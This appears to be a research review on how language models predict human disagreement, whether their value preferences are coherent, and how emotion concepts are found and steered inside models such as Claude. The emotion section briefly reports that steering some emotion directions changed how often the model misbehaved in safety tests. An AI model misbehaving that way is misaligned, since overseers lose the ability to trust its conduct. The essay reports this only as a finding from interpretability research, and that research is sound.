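Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people given the same request might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

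Prompts can change the pattern somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to be a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But many more answers couldn't be classified, and the number of distinct ideas didn't reliably rise.

Jiang and colleagues also tested models as judges. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with models' scores. The scores matched people less well for answers that divided the raters, and for answers that people considered about equally good. One would expect some drop for any judge, because there is less difference in quality to detect. But developers use such scores in post-training, and if a model consistently scores one of two equally good answers higher, models trained on its scores will favor that answer too.

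### Training on the disagreement itself

One could object that nobody has trained these models to predict how people disagree, and that they give a single best answer because developers reward them for it. There is good evidence for this objection. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on pairs of sentences that 100 people each had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The model stated a probability for each label. One version of the training rewarded it for putting more probability on the majority label. Another rewarded it for bringing its probabilities closer to the human split, with extra weight for items that divided people.

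Before training, the average Jensen-Shannon distance from people was 0.375. (The distance is the square root of the divergence, so these figures can't be compared with those for Reddit comments.) Training on majority labels raised it to 0.477, although the model became better at naming the majority. Training on the human split reduced it to 0.181 and made the model even better at naming the majority. Without the extra weighting, the distance still fell to 0.192. This was reinforcement learning, which is also used to train reasoning models, so the method can teach a model about disagreement if it rewards matching the human split. The gain was much smaller for emotion in recorded speech, where the distance fell from 0.640 to 0.544.

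An easier remedy is to correct the model's answers without changing the model. If a model's answers include disapproval far more often than people's do, a small set of human labels is enough to calculate a correction for each emotion. The best method that Inoshita and colleagues tried reduced Llama's divergence from 0.58 to 0.50 (14%) and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.56 to 0.49, but slightly increased Qwen3-8B's. All three remained well above the fine-tuned model's 0.30.

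Both remedies need labels from several people for each item, and a model trained on one group's labels learns how that group disagrees. It learns how many people hold each view, but not necessarily why. For example, a model could learn that sarcastic comments usually annoy 40% of readers and predict the same for a new one, without any representation of how those readers interpreted it.

For each pair of sentences, one team in the Learning With Disagreements competition instead had a language model write 128 explanations for the possible labels. It grouped the explanations that had the same meaning and used the variety of the groups to help predict how people would split over the labels. The team tied for first place on that dataset, with about half the error of a system that always gave the most common distribution. The team it tied with had used the annotators' own written explanations.

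## Do a model's answers about values hold together?

Questions about values often have no agreed answer, but researchers can still check whether a model's answers fit together and whether they stay the same when only the wording changes. If half of a group calls a remark cold and the other half calls it honest, each person may still have consistent values. But if a single model gives both answers, it is less clear that it has values at all.

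### From choices to preferences

Much of this work uses forced choices. Researchers describe two outcomes, ask which one the model would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B" as a reply. After asking about many pairs, they try to assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that in every pair the model chose the outcome with the higher number.

Suppose a model has to choose between three ways of caring for an elderly father. It prefers nursing him at home to hiring a live-in nurse, a live-in nurse to a care home, and a care home to nursing him at home. The utilities would have to satisfy

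U(home) > U(nurse) > U(care home) > U(home)

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself. Any ranking of the three gets at least one choice wrong. These preferences form a cycle, and someone who acted on them could keep swapping one arrangement for a better one and end up back at the start. If the model chose by tossing a coin, two of the eight possible patterns would be cycles, so a random chooser has a cycle rate of 25%.

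Because models don't always repeat their answers, researchers usually fit probabilities. One common method treats each utility as varying around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

P(1 over 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ turns the difference into a probability using the normal bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the first outcome should win 84% of the time. Now suppose the model made each choice in the care example 80% of the time. With equal variances, the best fit gives all three arrangements the same average and predicts 50% for every pair. The gap between 80% and 50% shows that no single ranking explains the choices.

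### Coherence in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers presented each pair to the models repeatedly, in both orders.

Models that did better on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, also had more coherent preferences. They chose more decisively, and their fitted utilities better predicted choices left out of the fitting. The cycle rate fell below 1% for the largest models. Probes could read the utilities from the internal activity of larger models. The utilities also predicted some answers that models gave in their own words. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility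 more than 60% of the time.

GPT-4o's ranking also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, or put the questions in the middle of a long programming task.

A stable ranking may not reflect values. A model that always chose the longer description would have no cycles in its preferences, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The museum answers and the translations are evidence against a rule that crude. But a model could also produce a stable ranking from its knowledge of what people usually welcome, without any commitment of its own.

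The method also has trouble when a model has no clear preference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as a way of expressing indifference, and average the answers from the two orders, which gives each option 50%. The utilities fit better after this averaging, which supports their interpretation.

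But a person who is torn might also choose each option half the time. Improving one option slightly can help distinguish being torn from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two cars will take the one that comes with an extra $10, while someone torn between caring for her father and caring for her child will still be torn if one choice comes with $10. The jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to show which description fits GPT-4o.

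### Making one option better

A model that prefers one outcome to another should normally still prefer that outcome after it improves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with 100 of the statements from Mazeika and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each by varying the quality or severity of one thing, as one might replace a poor generator with an excellent one. The researchers left out statements that differed only in an amount, such as a sum of money.

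Each of the seven versions was then an option against the same 30 comparison statements, 20 times per pair. For each comparison statement, the share of choices that a version wins should never fall as the version improves:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

If the fourth version wins 50% of the time and the fifth wins 48%, the series fails. With 100 statements and 30 comparisons, each model produces 3,000 series, and its score is the percentage that pass. These are the scores for the models tested both with and without reasoning:

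| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Even the best model, from early 2026, failed on one series in five. Reasoning before answering raised the score of every model except GLM-4.5. Larger models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and when neither model used reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, also did better than GPT-5.4.

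When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 91% to 99% of the time. A model's preferences might therefore form a cycle, in which it prefers an excellent generator to a decent one, a decent generator to a kayak, and a kayak to an excellent generator.

### Why the two results can both be right

Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles among randomly chosen triples of very different outcomes. A model is unlikely to produce a cycle from an asteroid impact, a kayak and a fall in poverty, because they differ so much. The seven versions of a statement are much closer together, so a small disturbance can reverse a choice even if the model's overall ranking is reliable.

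Ajayi and colleagues' score is also strict, because one small dip fails a whole series. If each of the six steps had an independent 95% chance of not falling, only 74% of series would pass. GPT-5.4 Mini's score with reasoning could mean that it goes wrong at about one step in twenty. The researchers' figures show that the models did respond to the improvements. For 95% of model-statement combinations, knowing which version was on offer helped to predict choices that the researchers had set aside for testing.

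The score is lenient in another way, because a series that never changes also passes. A model that prefers the kayak to all seven generators gets full marks. This may be reasonable if one option is far better than the other, but it can also hide a failure to notice improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, yet only 58% of its series showed a statistically detectable rise, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed a rise in 86% of its series but scored only 25.3.

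In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning reduced the share of series with a detectable rise, so some of the higher scores with reasoning may come from flatter series. Flatter series can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning also made these models' choices easier to predict from the version on offer.

Some reversals may also have been reasonable, because an "improved" version might have changed more than the intended property. Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 whether each step in their 146 draft sets changed only that property. Every step clearly passed in just nine sets, and the researchers kept sets with inconclusive results if they passed the other checks.

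The models did worse on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing conflicts in their training text, where people disagree more about the first two subjects. If so, some of the incoherence comes from combining the views of many people, each of whom may be consistent. But the evidence is limited to only one set of statements about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

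### When the format changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, changed the format of 180 survey questions in ways that shouldn't affect a model's answers. One question asks how important religion is in your life, with four answers from "very important" to "not at all important". The researchers reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the answer's text instead of its number. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

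Answers from people in 15 countries had a between-country standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the survey's format often moved a model's answers by more than that. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model's values resemble one country's or another's, depending on how the survey lists its options.

This may not conflict with the stable rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found when they reworded questions, because they averaged over both orders of the options and then checked whether outcomes kept their relative positions. If a model shifts every answer one step towards "very important", its ranking of what matters most stays the same, but its average answer may now match a different country's.

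Khan and colleagues also tested values indirectly, by having models judge job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated which applicant they preferred. The researchers changed the rating scale, asked for reasons first, or gave the model a different role. Preferences shifted significantly (p < 0.01) in 13 of 24 combinations of change and cultural value. Asking for reasons had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks, but almost none on preferences about hierarchy.

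Some of these changes are not trivial. The researchers expected a hiring manager, a career coach and a job applicant to agree about what makes a good letter, but an applicant might reasonably like a bold letter that worries a manager. Reversing the order of a list of answers is a clearer test because it gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

### Are some lives worth more to GPT-4o?

The most striking disagreement about format concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They reached this figure by fitting a curve for each country,

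U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives, and finding the numbers at which two curves have equal utility. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. With a difference of 0.23, the rate is about 1.3 when a is 1, but about 10 when a is 0.1. A ten-to-one rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or from a slight preference in a model that responds weakly to numbers.

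Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would save, using the 11 countries from the earlier study. When "no preference" was an option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Without that option, it chose people from some countries more often than people from others. They conclude that the forced choice contributed heavily to the apparent bias.

Their result doesn't fully answer the original claim. A model may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply and still favour one country when a task requires a decision. Mazeika and colleagues similarly note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright. Someone who values two lives equally must still pick one if forced to choose, but would not let ten people die to save one. A better test would therefore offer a choice between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, and include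 the neutral option.

### A narrow range of values

A model's individual answers can change while its average profile stays fairly stable. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey that about 95,000 people answered between 2017 and 2022. They asked each question in 625 invented situations that varied in economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy, so each model gave about 150,000 answers.

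The researchers converted the answers into scores for the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranged these in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Concern for others, for example, is opposite the pursuit of status and success. Each survey question counted for a value, against it or not at all, so the researchers could compare every person and model on the same ten scores.

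The average distance between people was 0.53. The 12 closed-source models reported in detail were on average 0.98 from the human mean, with GPT-5 at 0.97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.51. Nine of the 12 were closest to a type of person who values novelty, power and independence. About a tenth of the survey's respondents are of this type. About half of all the models reported in detail varied less across the 625 situations than people vary within any country. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a narrow core of values in place of human diversity.

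Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were exceptions. They were 0.61 and 0.64 from the human mean, and their answers varied about three times as much as the average closed-source model's.

Comparing the variety in a model's answers with the variety in a country's is uneven, because the country's answers come from many people and the model's come from one respondent in many situations. A person with firm values would also vary less than her country does. Models from different companies clustered together, which is better evidence of narrowness. However, people answered the survey without the invented situations given to the models. Those situations moved the models' scores and may account for some of the distance between models and people.

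Asking models to represent different countries doesn't reliably restore the variety. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models gave different countries similar profiles, near the middle of almost every scale, unlike the survey data. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as a typical person from a given country, the models' answers differed from people's answers about six times as much as people in different countries differed from each other. With optimised prompts, they differed about twice as much.

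### Inconsistency with reasons behind it

People's answers change with wording too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as letting 400 die, only 22% chose it. Survey researchers have also long known that the order of options and the design of rating scales affect answers.

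The studies of models therefore need human comparisons that they mostly lack. Khan and colleagues compare the effect of format on models with the differences between countries, but the effect of the same format changes on people would be a closer comparison. Mazeika and colleagues give no human cycle rate for their outcomes, and Ajayi and colleagues didn't test people on the same choices. A model's score of 80% might be better or worse than an ordinary person's.

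Some human inconsistency also has reasons behind it. Imagine that a daughter makes the three cyclic choices about her father's care. She has three considerations, which rank the arrangements differently:

| Consideration | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| His wish to have her near | Home | Nurse | Care home |
| Medical attention | Nurse | Care home | Home |
| Cost | Care home | Home | Nurse |

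If she always picks the option that is better on two of the three considerations, she will prefer nursing him at home to hiring a nurse, hiring a nurse to a care home, and a care home to nursing him at home. Her preferences form a cycle, although she can defend every choice. She may need to decide which consideration matters most, but her answers reflect a real conflict between things she values.

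Her answers should change if her reasons change, but not if someone lists the options in reverse. If insurance began to pay for the nurse, hiring the nurse would become the cheapest option and nursing him herself the most expensive. She would then prefer the nurse to both other options, and the cycle would disappear. A model whose answers came from the same conflict would show the same pattern. If its answers changed with the order of the options but not with the insurance, the conflict would explain very little about them.

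The situations in Zhang and colleagues' study can provide reasons of this kind, since danger to a community may be a good reason to care more about security. When models wrote out their reasoning, they responded 10% to 14% less to economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy, but 13% more to risk. This shift might be better judgment or a new bias, depending on whether the risk was relevant to the question. We can't tell which from the models' written reasons alone, because a model may be able to write a plausible defence of either answer. A stronger test would be to change the facts a defence relies on and check whether the answer changes too.

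## What do emotions and values look like inside a model?

When a model can defend either of two answers, its arguments are weak evidence of what caused it to choose one. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can look for the cause there by searching for a pattern that represents fear, relief or moral goodness, then altering it to see whether the model's answers change.

Much of the evidence concerns emotions and comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns corresponding to 171 emotion words.

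### Finding a concept's direction

A model's activity at a word is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If texts about fear tend to produce points on one side of that space, researchers can use simple arithmetic to calculate the direction that leads towards fear.

Researchers start with texts that express the concept. For each emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. They told Claude not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through behaviour, bodily sensations, thoughts and circumstances. They then fed the stories, about 205,000 in all, back to the model, recorded its activity from the 50th token onwards, and averaged the activity for each emotion.

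Next, they subtracted the average over all the emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction, and leaves a difference d for each emotion e:

d = m(e) − m(all)

Some of that difference may have nothing to do with emotion. Stories about boredom might happen to have shorter sentences, for example. To find such variation, the researchers recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues and calculated the main directions p₁, p₂ and so on in which it varied. They then removed the part of d that lay along those directions:

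v = d − Σ (d · pₖ) pₖ

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. Since each pₖ has length 1, the result is how far d extends along pₖ.

Suppose a model's activity consists of only two numbers. Stories of relief average (5, 4), stories of sadness (3, −2) and stories of anger (1, −2). Subtracting the overall average, (3, 0), from the relief average gives d = (2, 4) for relief. Neutral texts differ only in the first number, which reflects how formal the writing is. Removing that part from d leaves v = (0, 4).

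The score of a new text with activity h is h · v divided by the length of v. A stiff letter from a bank, at (9, −1), scores −1 for relief, and a relieved text message, at (1, 2), scores 2. If the researchers had used d instead of v, the letter would have scored 3.1 and the message 2.2, so the letter would have scored as more relieved than the message.

The correction can make a large difference. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) applied the method to two small Qwen models and found that one direction accounted for over 99% of the variation in neutral text at the layers they studied. They scored how well the emotion directions separated different emotions, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Removing the neutral variation raised the average score from about 0.6 to almost 0.9. In Claude, the main findings held with or without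 the correction.

If a direction separates emotions in texts like those used to calculate it, the model's activity contains information about emotion. If it also works on quite different texts, the information isn't tied to accidents of the original ones, which was a doubt about the probes for ambiguous telescope sentences. But neither result shows that the model uses the information, so researchers also steer with the direction, changing the activity from h to h′:

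h′ = h + sN v/|v|

Here N is the typical size of the activity, |v| is the length of v, and s is the strength. In the two-number model, adding 4 along the relief direction moves a text from (1, −1) to (1, 3). If the model uses that direction, it should continue the text as though the writer were relieved. When Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude complete the sentence "He feels", steering toward each of 12 emotions made the word for that emotion more likely.

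### Stereotypes and word associations

The researchers also tested the directions on a large collection of ordinary documents and conversations, where each direction was most active on passages that illustrate its emotion. They also wrote 12 messages that suggested an emotion without naming it, and the intended directions became active. In one message, a person says their dog died that morning after fourteen years together and they don't know what to do with his things.

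Claude wrote the stories, so the directions may capture only its stock picture of each emotion. The published examples give some support for this concern. Two of the five nervous characters wipe their sweaty palms on their jeans, and so do a guilty one and a desperate one. Two of the five sad characters have a hollow feeling in the chest. Banning the word "sad" still leaves the other words that usually go with sadness.

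Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much that vocabulary explains. He used older, fixed word vectors and represented each story as the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 that a small Qwen model had written for 12 emotions under the same instructions.

The averaged vectors ranked a story about the matching emotion above a story about a different one 84% to 88% of the time. They matched 41% to 51% of stories to the right emotion, compared with 8% for guessing. Directions calculated from the emotion words, without any stories, ranked the right story higher 75% to 80% of the time. Barenholtz also tried comments written by people, and excluding every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the scores by only about one percentage point.

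So being able to read an emotion from a model's activity, even on new topics and without the emotion's name, doesn't show that the model represents the emotion as more than a set of associated words. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that Claude has only word associations. He notes that his method can't address evidence from steering or from tests that change the situation but keep almost the same wording.

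Sofroniew and colleagues ran such a test by changing only the dose in a user's message. The user says they have taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for advice. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active just before the reply and the "calm" direction became less active.

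In another version, the user feels "really great" because all the pain has gone, and wants help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made little systematic difference in the model's early layers, but it made the "terrified" direction more active in later layers. The message is equally cheerful in both cases, so its emotional vocabulary can't explain the change. The model must have combined the dose with what it had learned about the drug. The direction also reflected the danger rather than the user's mood.

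Negation gives similar evidence. In early layers, the direction for an emotion was active whether a user reported feeling that emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, its activation had dropped almost to zero when the user reported not feeling it. An average of fixed word vectors would barely distinguish the two reports.

These results answer the objection that the directions respond only to emotional words. They don't fully answer the objection about stereotypes, because a stereotype can include knowledge of situations. Almost anyone would find an overdose frightening, so the dose test measures only whether the directions match the typical reaction. Steering wouldn't rule out stereotypes either, since a model that had only stereotypes of emotion would produce them when steered. A harder test would use accounts by people who felt something unusual, such as a widower who was mainly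 bored at the funeral, and check whether the directions matched the reported feeling or the typical one.

### Emotions and the model's choices

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what Claude says it would rather do. They listed 64 activities and had the model choose one from every possible pair. From its choices, they calculated an Elo rating for each activity, as is done for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, putting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

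They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the words describing it activated each emotion direction. Activities that activated "blissful" more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74). Among the exceptions, working on something "genuinely boring" activated "blissful" about as much as being thanked for help, but its rating was almost 1,200 points lower.

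For the steering test, the researchers added an emotion direction to the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half unchanged. "Blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gained 212 points would win 77% of its comparisons with an activity that had been rated equally before, while one that lost 303 points would win 15%. Across the 35 emotions tested, those that correlated most strongly with the model's preferences also changed them most (a correlation of 0.85).

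The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the steering was strong (s = 0.5). The researchers also had the model describe activities while they steered it. With "blissful" at 0.3, it called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity", so it still recognised the fraud but judged it differently. At 0.5, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and didn't mention fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model losing track of the activity and choosing something that seemed pleasant. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering can confuse the model in this way.

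The effects also depended largely on whether an emotion is pleasant. The experiment is good evidence that the model's choices respond to the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, but weaker evidence that bliss affects them differently than joy or pride does.

Steering also helped locate where the model uses this information. The "blissful" and "hostile" directions correlated with preferences about equally well at every depth the researchers examined, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

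Steering with some of the directions also changed how often the model misbehaved in safety tests. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person feeling an emotion and that depend on these internal representations. They stress that this doesn't imply subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the findings as evidence of "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

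### Whose emotion, and for how long?

The emotion directions in Claude mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text that comes next. If Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's when the story ends. Human emotions are more persistent, so someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

The model can still keep track of which person feels which emotion. In 16 test passages, two people felt different emotions. When a later word such as "her" referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. The model can use attention to recover an emotion from earlier in the text, so it has no obvious need to keep the emotion active throughout.

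Claude has one set of emotion directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other party in the conversation. The two sets are almost at right angles, so a high score on one has little effect on the other, and the model can represent an angry user and a calm reply at the same time. The sets depend on whose turn it is, so they swap between the user and the assistant when the speaker changes. The same pattern appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

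Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a pattern that would show a character's lasting emotional state even when the character hid it or talked about something else. They trained a classifier on such dialogues. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of new examples, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. If the model represents lasting states, it may do so in a form that such classifiers can't detect.

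### When two feelings apply at once

The experiments on separate people and speakers don't address conflicting feelings in one person, like the woman who was both relieved and heartbroken at her father's death. Each training story was also about a character with a single assigned emotion, and the 171 words include "relieved", "grief-stricken" and "nostalgic" but not "ambivalent", "torn" or "bittersweet".

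Some of the experiments come close to showing mixed emotions. In one message, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" lately and that they are throwing a big anniversary party. A second version is identical except that the marriage has been "really good". The "happy" direction was much less active before the reply to the first message. The model had evidently taken the troubled marriage into account when interpreting the party, but a lower score for happiness doesn't show that it represented happiness and sadness together. The researchers also found a pattern for "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry, but this is a conflict between a feeling and its display rather than between two feelings.

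Mixed feelings are difficult to read from a model's activity because of how the emotion directions are arranged. Similar emotions have similar directions, while happiness and sadness have partly opposite ones. If the cosine between those two is −0.6, a purely happy text that moves the activity one unit along the happiness direction scores 1 for happiness and −0.6 for sadness. A text that moves it one unit along both directions scores 0.4 for each. If the directions were exact opposites, the two movements would cancel out, and a bittersweet text would score 0 for both, the same as a text with no feeling.

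Psychologists had similar trouble with the middle of their rating scales. The overall arrangement of emotions in Claude also resembles their circumplex model. The direction along which the 171 emotions differ most corresponds to how pleasant people find them (a correlation of 0.81), and the next corresponds to how intense they are (0.66).

But this is weak evidence that the model treats happiness and sadness as incompatible, because subtracting the average creates some of the opposition. With only two emotions, the subtraction would have made their directions exact opposites, whatever the emotions were. With 171, the effect is much smaller, but each direction still measures how an emotion differs from the others rather than how much of it is present. In research on pain that Barenholtz re-examined, the cosine between the directions for pain and fear rose from 0.12 to 0.58 when the researchers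 compared both with neutral sentences instead of a mixture that included fear.

The model might also represent the woman's relief when it processes one word and her grief when it processes another, then use both when it writes a reply. Researchers studying ambivalence would therefore need to examine whole passages. They could calculate a direction from accounts of mixed feelings, then test it the same way as the Golden Gate Bridge pattern.

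### Other models

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) repeated part of the analysis in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and found the same basic arrangement as in Claude. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers then tested both models on both sets of stories. The main difference between emotions again corresponded to how pleasant people find them, with correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma.

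The correlation appeared at different depths in different models. In Apertus, it was close to zero through the first half of the network's 32 layers and exceeded 0.6 by layer 21. In Gemma, it peaked by layer 16 of 42. On the stories that Apertus had written, it then fell almost to zero within a few layers. Even within one model, the direction that best matched pleasantness changed from layer to layer. So a researcher can't assume that a direction from one model's middle layers will have a counterpart at the same depth in another.

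How closely each model's second direction matched human ratings of intensity depended on who wrote the stories. The correlation was above 0.4 in both models with Gemma's stories, but not much above 0.2 in either with Apertus's. This supports part of the objection about stereotypes, because the writer's way of portraying emotion affected what the researchers found in both models.

Van der Ben and colleagues didn't test steering, so their results concern only how the directions are arranged, which is the part that word associations explain most easily. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves expected that a simple system of word vectors might show something similar.

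Khan and colleagues tested whether models use such directions to decide if a text is positive or negative. They calculated directions for eight emotions from Reddit comments that people had written and labelled, rather than from stories written by models. In the two Qwen models, a classifier given only the eight emotion scores got 89% and 91% of tweets right. One given all the activity at that layer did only slightly better (92% and 93%), and one given random directions did little better than guessing.

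The researchers then removed the emotion directions from the models' activity while the models themselves classified tweets. Accuracy fell by more than 9 percentage points in both models. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point, but it also changed the activity much less. When the researchers weakened the emotion removal so that both changed the activity equally, it lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points more than the random removal in one model and 1.1 points more in the other. For film reviews, the differences were about 0.6 points and could have been due to chance. The models therefore seem to make some use of these directions when classifying tweets, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the classifier's 90% accuracy might suggest.

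The directions may not be specifically emotional, either. Between 41% and 67% of the direction that separated positive from negative texts lay within the space of the eight emotions, so removing that space also removes much of the general difference between positive and negative texts. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

### Kinds of good

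Claude's ratings of the 64 activities are also evidence about values. The highest-rated activity, at 2885, was "openly admit when you are uncertain or might be wrong". Sitting with uncertainty without needing to resolve it scored 2070, well above receiving contradictory instructions and having to choose between them (1283). These are stated preferences, and a model could rank admitting uncertainty first and still give a user one confident explanation of a friend's silence.

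Much of this ranking seems to come from the text on which the model first trained, because the model's preferences before post-training were already very similar to those of the finished assistant. The main exception was unsafe or misaligned activities, the developers' main concern, which the model consistently liked less after post-training.

The experiment can't show which kind of value the model was responding to. An act can be good because it is kind, a sentence because it is grammatical, and a purchase because it is cheap. People can usually tell these apart, so they can recognize that a threatening letter is well written. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that moral, grammatical and economic goodness overlap in many language models.

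The two-number model can show what such an overlap might do. Let the first number represent how kind the described act is, and the second represent grammar alone. Suppose researchers calculate a "grammar" direction of (0.6, 0.8), which partly measures kindness. Two equally grammatical sentences, one about a kind act at (5, 5) and one about a cruel act at (−5, 5), would then score 7 and 1 for grammar. Steering the model towards good grammar would also push it towards kindness.

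Steering alone therefore can't show that a direction represents moral goodness. If steering makes a model's answers more charitable, the cause might be a moral concept or a general tendency to approve, like the one that made fraud sound heartwarming. To tell these apart, researchers could use grammatical and ungrammatical sentences about both kind and cruel acts, then calculate one direction from pairs that differ only in kindness and another from pairs that differ only in grammar. They would also need to check that a direction calculated from general statements about kindness responds to descriptions of particular kind acts that don't call them kind.

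Some overlap is expected and may be harmless. English uses "good" for prose, bargains and deeds, and people praise and recommend all three in many of the same words. The overlap becomes a fault when it affects a judgment that should depend on only one kind of goodness, as when a model gives a sentence a lower grammar score because it describes something cruel.

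## What can a test score show about understanding?

Researchers who can't examine a model's internal activity have to judge its understanding from its answers. A test includes only a few of the possible questions, and quite different processes can produce the same answers. For example, a reply that a bereaved woman may be both relieved and heartbroken could come from thinking about her situation, from remembering a similar case, or from a habit of saying what people like to hear.

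*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, recommends building simple systems that match a model's score by means nobody would call understanding. If such a system can be built, the score alone is no reason to credit the model with understanding. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors served this purpose for stories about emotions.

### A machine that looks up every reply

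In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took this idea to its extreme. He imagined programmers who write out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new remark, it searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine has a sensible reply to anything a person types in that hour, yet Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

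Block was attacking a definition, on which intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. One counterexample refutes a definition, even if nobody could build it, and nobody could build this one. Block's own rough figures allow 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each remark would save space, but the person's 50 remarks could still form 10⁷⁵⁰ sequences.

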